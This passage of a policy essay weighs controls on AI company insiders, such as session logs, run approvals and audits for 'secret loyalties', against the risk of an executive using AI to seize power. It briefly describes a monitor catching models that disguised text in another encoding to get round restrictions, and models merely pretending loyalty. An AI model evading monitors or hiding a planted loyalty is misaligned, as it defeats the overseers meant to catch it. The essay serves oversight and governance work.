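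That is far too pessimistic for a single company, because its rivals would develop many of the same treatments, and clinical trials would hold up medicines even if research went faster. People who think AI is advancing too quickly would count the week's delay as a benefit. Still, the break-even point can change by a factor of a thousand depending on what benefits someone expects from AI research.

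### Comparing each control with a lighter one

The necessity test avoids some of this difficulty because it compares a control with the next lighter one instead of with nothing. Suppose insiders at the same company have a one in 10,000 chance each year of carrying out a power grab that would cause a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. The shares of risk in the table are invented. The approval costs come from the earlier example, in which researchers lost 5% of their time if every training run needed approval and 0.1% if only 2% of runs did.

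| Control added | Share of the risk it removes | Value per year | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of complete logs | 50% | $500 million | $10 million |
| Approval for the riskiest 2% of runs | a further 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Approval for every run | a further 2% | $20 million | $490 million |

As a package, the controls cost $510 million and are worth $620 million, so they pass. But the company would be much better off without approval for every run, which costs $490 million and adds only $20 million of protection. The package passes because the log is such good value, and evidence that blanket approval is wasteful does not count against the log.

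Even if the company put a high enough price on the loss to make blanket approval look worthwhile, it could probably remove more risk by spending the $490 million a year on more reviewers or a second outside audit.

There is some reason to expect a log to provide much of the protection. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, someone who wanted to create a secret loyalty would most likely tell an automated AI researcher to do it. Reviewers could therefore focus on conversations between people and models, which are a small part of what the models produce. Few people would be plausible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, and reviewers would need to catch each of them only once. This depends on the log including the chief executive's sessions.

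Some companies already pay for most of the monitoring these controls would need. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites a report by OpenAI that an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with review within about 30 minutes. The monitor has flagged models that tried to get round restrictions, for example by disguising text in another encoding. The chief executive's campaign request could fall outside this system, because it covers coding and is designed to catch misbehaving models. Extending such a system to executives' other sessions would cost much less than building a new one.

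### Estimates of the risk

The most direct published estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. Someone who thought AI had a 50% chance of taking over would halve these figures to get an overall probability. But the range covers only a chief executive who seizes power alone, and AI Futures Project thinks the chance is higher if small groups are included.

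Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and called the number "very made up". Davidson thought that a couple of the necessary steps were each less likely than not. Someone would have to be willing to do something as egregious as creating a secret loyalty, and the plan would then have to work. If each step has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%, which Davidson treated as roughly the same range. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence?* applies Davidson's 10% to a 30-year period and compares it with perhaps 2% without AI. Both figures include coups by heads of state, so the risk from AI companies alone must be smaller.

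These are guesses by people who study the danger because they find it worrying. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a partial check because it surveyed a broader panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert and superforecaster expected little change. But the question covered every cause of authoritarian rule, and the experts who gave high figures mostly pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, which are tools of governments, so a chief executive's coup would be a small part of that 25%.

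No sceptic seems to have published an estimate of how likely such a coup is, though reasons for a low estimate are easy to find. Besides the possibility that no company gains a lasting lead, 80,000 Hours mentions that AI may never become very good at persuasion, and that people who want power may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. In the AI Futures Project's account, a successful takeover also requires that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that other people cannot reliably check those goals, that one company is far ahead, and that its chief executive wants to rule. The group acknowledges a tension between the first two conditions, since developers who cannot check an AI's goals will struggle to know whether they instilled the right ones.

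A sceptic might put the chance that one company gets far enough ahead at one in five, the chance that its chief executive then tries to seize power at one in 20, and the chance of success at one in ten. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of a successful seizure. Spread over 30 years, that is about 0.0033% a year, compared with 0.35% a year for Davidson's 10%.

Controls that cost $200 million a year would be worth the money if they removed about 0.6% of the risk at Davidson's figure, or 60% at the sceptic's. Requiring approval for every run, at $500 million, would not be worth it at the sceptic's figure even if it removed all of the risk, but a $10 million log would need to remove only 3%. So people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree that the log is worth its cost, provided they accept $10 trillion as the cost of a power grab and the log works.

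### Whether a determined leader could remove the controls

A control that the chief executive can switch off fails the suitability part of the proportionality test, even if it imposes little burden. Forethought accepts that a power-seeking leader could remove some of its proposed controls and gives several reasons to adopt them anyway.

Many people who would seize power if it were easy would not work hard for the chance. A chief executive who already has unmonitored access to the best model might gradually start using it for politics. If he first had to dismantle a logging system, he would have to decide to do something plainly wrong. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that military coups have historically been common when people could get away with them, which suggests that opportunity matters a good deal.

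Research on ordinary crime supports this to some extent. *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), a British Home Office study by Patricia Mayhew and colleagues, examined the effects of requiring steering locks on cars. Thefts fell sharply in West Germany, which required the locks on all cars, but in Britain, which required them only on new cars, thieves turned to older ones. The British result is a warning against controls that cover engineers but exempt executives. However, the behavior of joyriders is weak evidence of how people who want to run a country would behave. Forethought's hope that such measures might prevent most attempts is a guess about motives, and it does not apply to a leader who has already decided to seize power.

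In that leader's case, Forethought instead argues that controls are hard to remove because other people notice and can resist. If directors, officials and staff regularly receive information about how a company uses its models, they will object when the company stops providing it.

Recent experience suggests that public scrutiny is not enough to restrain a company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause development, and on OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic weakened its commitments in public, and outsiders complained but had no power to stop it. There are also few people inside companies who might object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, and seven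 got zero for involving internal auditors. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee responsible for AI safety, though Anthropic's board has since set one up.

A chief executive would also be unlikely to abolish the log. Asking for an exemption, perhaps on the ground that some sessions contain legal advice, would be easier and attract much less attention. Automatic notices to outsiders therefore have to cover exemptions as well as changes to the review team.

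Companies can test whether the controls work. Forethought proposes a "red team" of staff who would attack the company's own defences under realistic conditions, trying to get hold of an unrestricted model and to insert a secret loyalty into a model. The board could also have a senior executive ask an engineer for unlogged access, to see how the engineer responds. Many companies already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails.

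Forethought's remaining reply uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose society's rules without knowing their own place in it. If five companies had an equal chance of pulling ahead, each chief executive would have a one-in-five chance of being able to seize power and a four-in-five chance of being under the power of someone else who could. Most would presumably accept a rule that restrained all five.

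Some leaders talk this way. Amodei has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that came about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, which ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of danger and said their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". But real chief executives are not behind a veil. The head of a company that is clearly ahead has less reason to accept limits, and some may believe the world would be better off with them in charge, so the reply is much stronger while the race is close.

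A chief executive also has a more selfish reason to accept limits, regardless of who is ahead. The AI Futures Project points out that an executive who takes power with loyal AI would look the same from outside as one whose AI is only pretending to be loyal. The executive might not know the difference either. Independent reviewers who search the logs and audit the models could protect the executive from wrongly trusting the AI.

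Together, the replies support controls that start early, cover everyone and alert outsiders to any exception. They give little reason to rely on a voluntary company policy to restrain a chief executive determined to get rid of it. Forethought notes that laws are harder to establish than company policies but also harder to remove.

### Strict rules for a few uses

Controls can be graded, though people who disagree about how burdensome they are often assume that they must apply to everybody or not exist at all. A company could log all internal use, including by executives, and require prior approval only for a short list of actions. The list might include access to helpful-only models, very large training runs, and any change to the logging system. Researchers would not need approval for ordinary experiments.

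A company could also tighten the rules as its models improve. The AI Futures Project wants tamper-proof oversight of all employees, including the chief executive, by the time AI can conceal its goals and pass them on to its successors. Forethought sets its deadline at the point when AI can first meaningfully help with a coup. Both deadlines make sense, but a company would struggle to prove it had reached either, and its managers would have an incentive to conclude that it had not. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for relying on safety thresholds that nobody can measure.

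A cruder trigger might work better. For instance, the rules could tighten once a company had used a model internally for 90 days without giving any outsider comparable access. Anyone who knew the dates could check whether the limit had passed, and the trigger would track the imbalance in access that Forethought fears. A company could evade it by calling each update a new model, so the 90 days would have to start with the first version.

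Expiry dates help protect against rules that outlive their purpose by forcing people to review them, but people may still decide to keep the rules. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Expiry also creates a risk for controls on insiders that it doesn't create for surveillance powers, because a chief executive could wait for the controls to lapse. It would be sensible to let the burdensome approval rules expire unless the board renews them, but to keep the log until independent directors vote to end it. A review every six months could use figures the system already produces, such as how long researchers waited, how many requests approvers refused, and how many alarms were false.

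Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets out criteria for policies that governments would not regret if the danger turned out to be small. Such policies should be cheap or useful even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous, should not put careful companies at a disadvantage, and should not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse. The criteria concern the automation of AI research, but they also apply well to power grabs. A log would also help a company catch thieves and misbehaving models, so it would be useful even if no chief executive ever planned a power grab. Requiring approval for every training run would be expensive, and it would put the most careful company behind its rivals unless they adopted it too.

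The five groups of controls differ a good deal on the points that critics raise.

| Controls | What existing law already covers | Research cost | Power given to administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and review | California and New York require summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but no log of executives' sessions | Low, though staff may censor themselves | They learn secrets but cannot block work |
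| Second-person approval and separation of duties | Securities law requires similar checks on payments and accounts, but not on training runs | Low for a few uses, high for every run | High: they can delay, refuse and play favourites |
| Limits on helpful-only models | Almost nothing specific, unless a company promises limits in a framework that California can enforce | High for safety researchers, low for most others | Moderate: they decide who may do sensitive research |
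| Audits for secret loyalties | Outside auditors check listed companies' accounts, but not their models | Moderate, and higher if new models come often | High: auditors see the model's internals, and someone chooses the auditors |
| Sharing information and access | Investors get financial disclosures, some states get safety summaries, and some whistleblowers have protection | Low for information, higher for secure access | Spread over more people, which makes leaks more likely |

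Existing law is weakest on helpful-only models, but a strict limit on them would do the most harm to safety research. Logging access would be a reasonable first step, with approval required only to take a copy of the model outside the monitored system. Audits are harder to replace with something lighter, since a log may miss a secret loyalty inserted before the log existed. Having two companies' models examine each other could reduce the auditors' power. Davidson argues that if the companies trained them separately, a secret loyalty in one would be little reason to expect the same loyalty in the other.

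### Acting now or waiting for evidence

People who accept a control may still disagree about when to introduce it. Forethought wants companies to start before AI can do much to help with a coup, because that ability could arrive quickly and good rules take time to design. It also hopes companies will set precedents while the use of AI agents in research is still new.

One reason to delay these controls is that people write better rules after they have seen the problem, though critics have not made the case for delay at length. The controls would burden a company immediately and might never bring any benefit. Early rules may also target the wrong threat. A company could spend years perfecting its approval process for training runs, then find that the real danger was an executive with an ordinary model and good political advice.

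David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choices that people could later correct at low cost. This again favours a log over a large approval system.

Waiting for evidence before adding controls makes most sense when the first failure is survivable. After Enron collapsed, Congress was still able to respond by passing Sarbanes-Oxley. A successful power grab might leave nobody able to learn from it, so the useful evidence would have to come from failed or abandoned attempts, which may go unrecorded without a log. Kwon and Casper observe that problems with released models become visible and companies often fix them, whereas the public gets no such signals from internal use.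 Critics who want evidence before accepting heavier controls therefore have a reason to want logging now.

A company can prepare the heavier controls without using them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were worried about the pace of development, not their own bosses, but a company could take the same approach to insiders. It could write the approval software, choose the approvers and rehearse with them, and leave ordinary research alone until a model reached a stated threshold.

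Such preparations take few resources, but they postpone the hardest decision, when to activate the controls, until the chief executive may have the most to gain from saying that the threshold is still some way off. It would be safer to leave that decision to independent directors or a regulator, who would need to know what the company's internal models could do.
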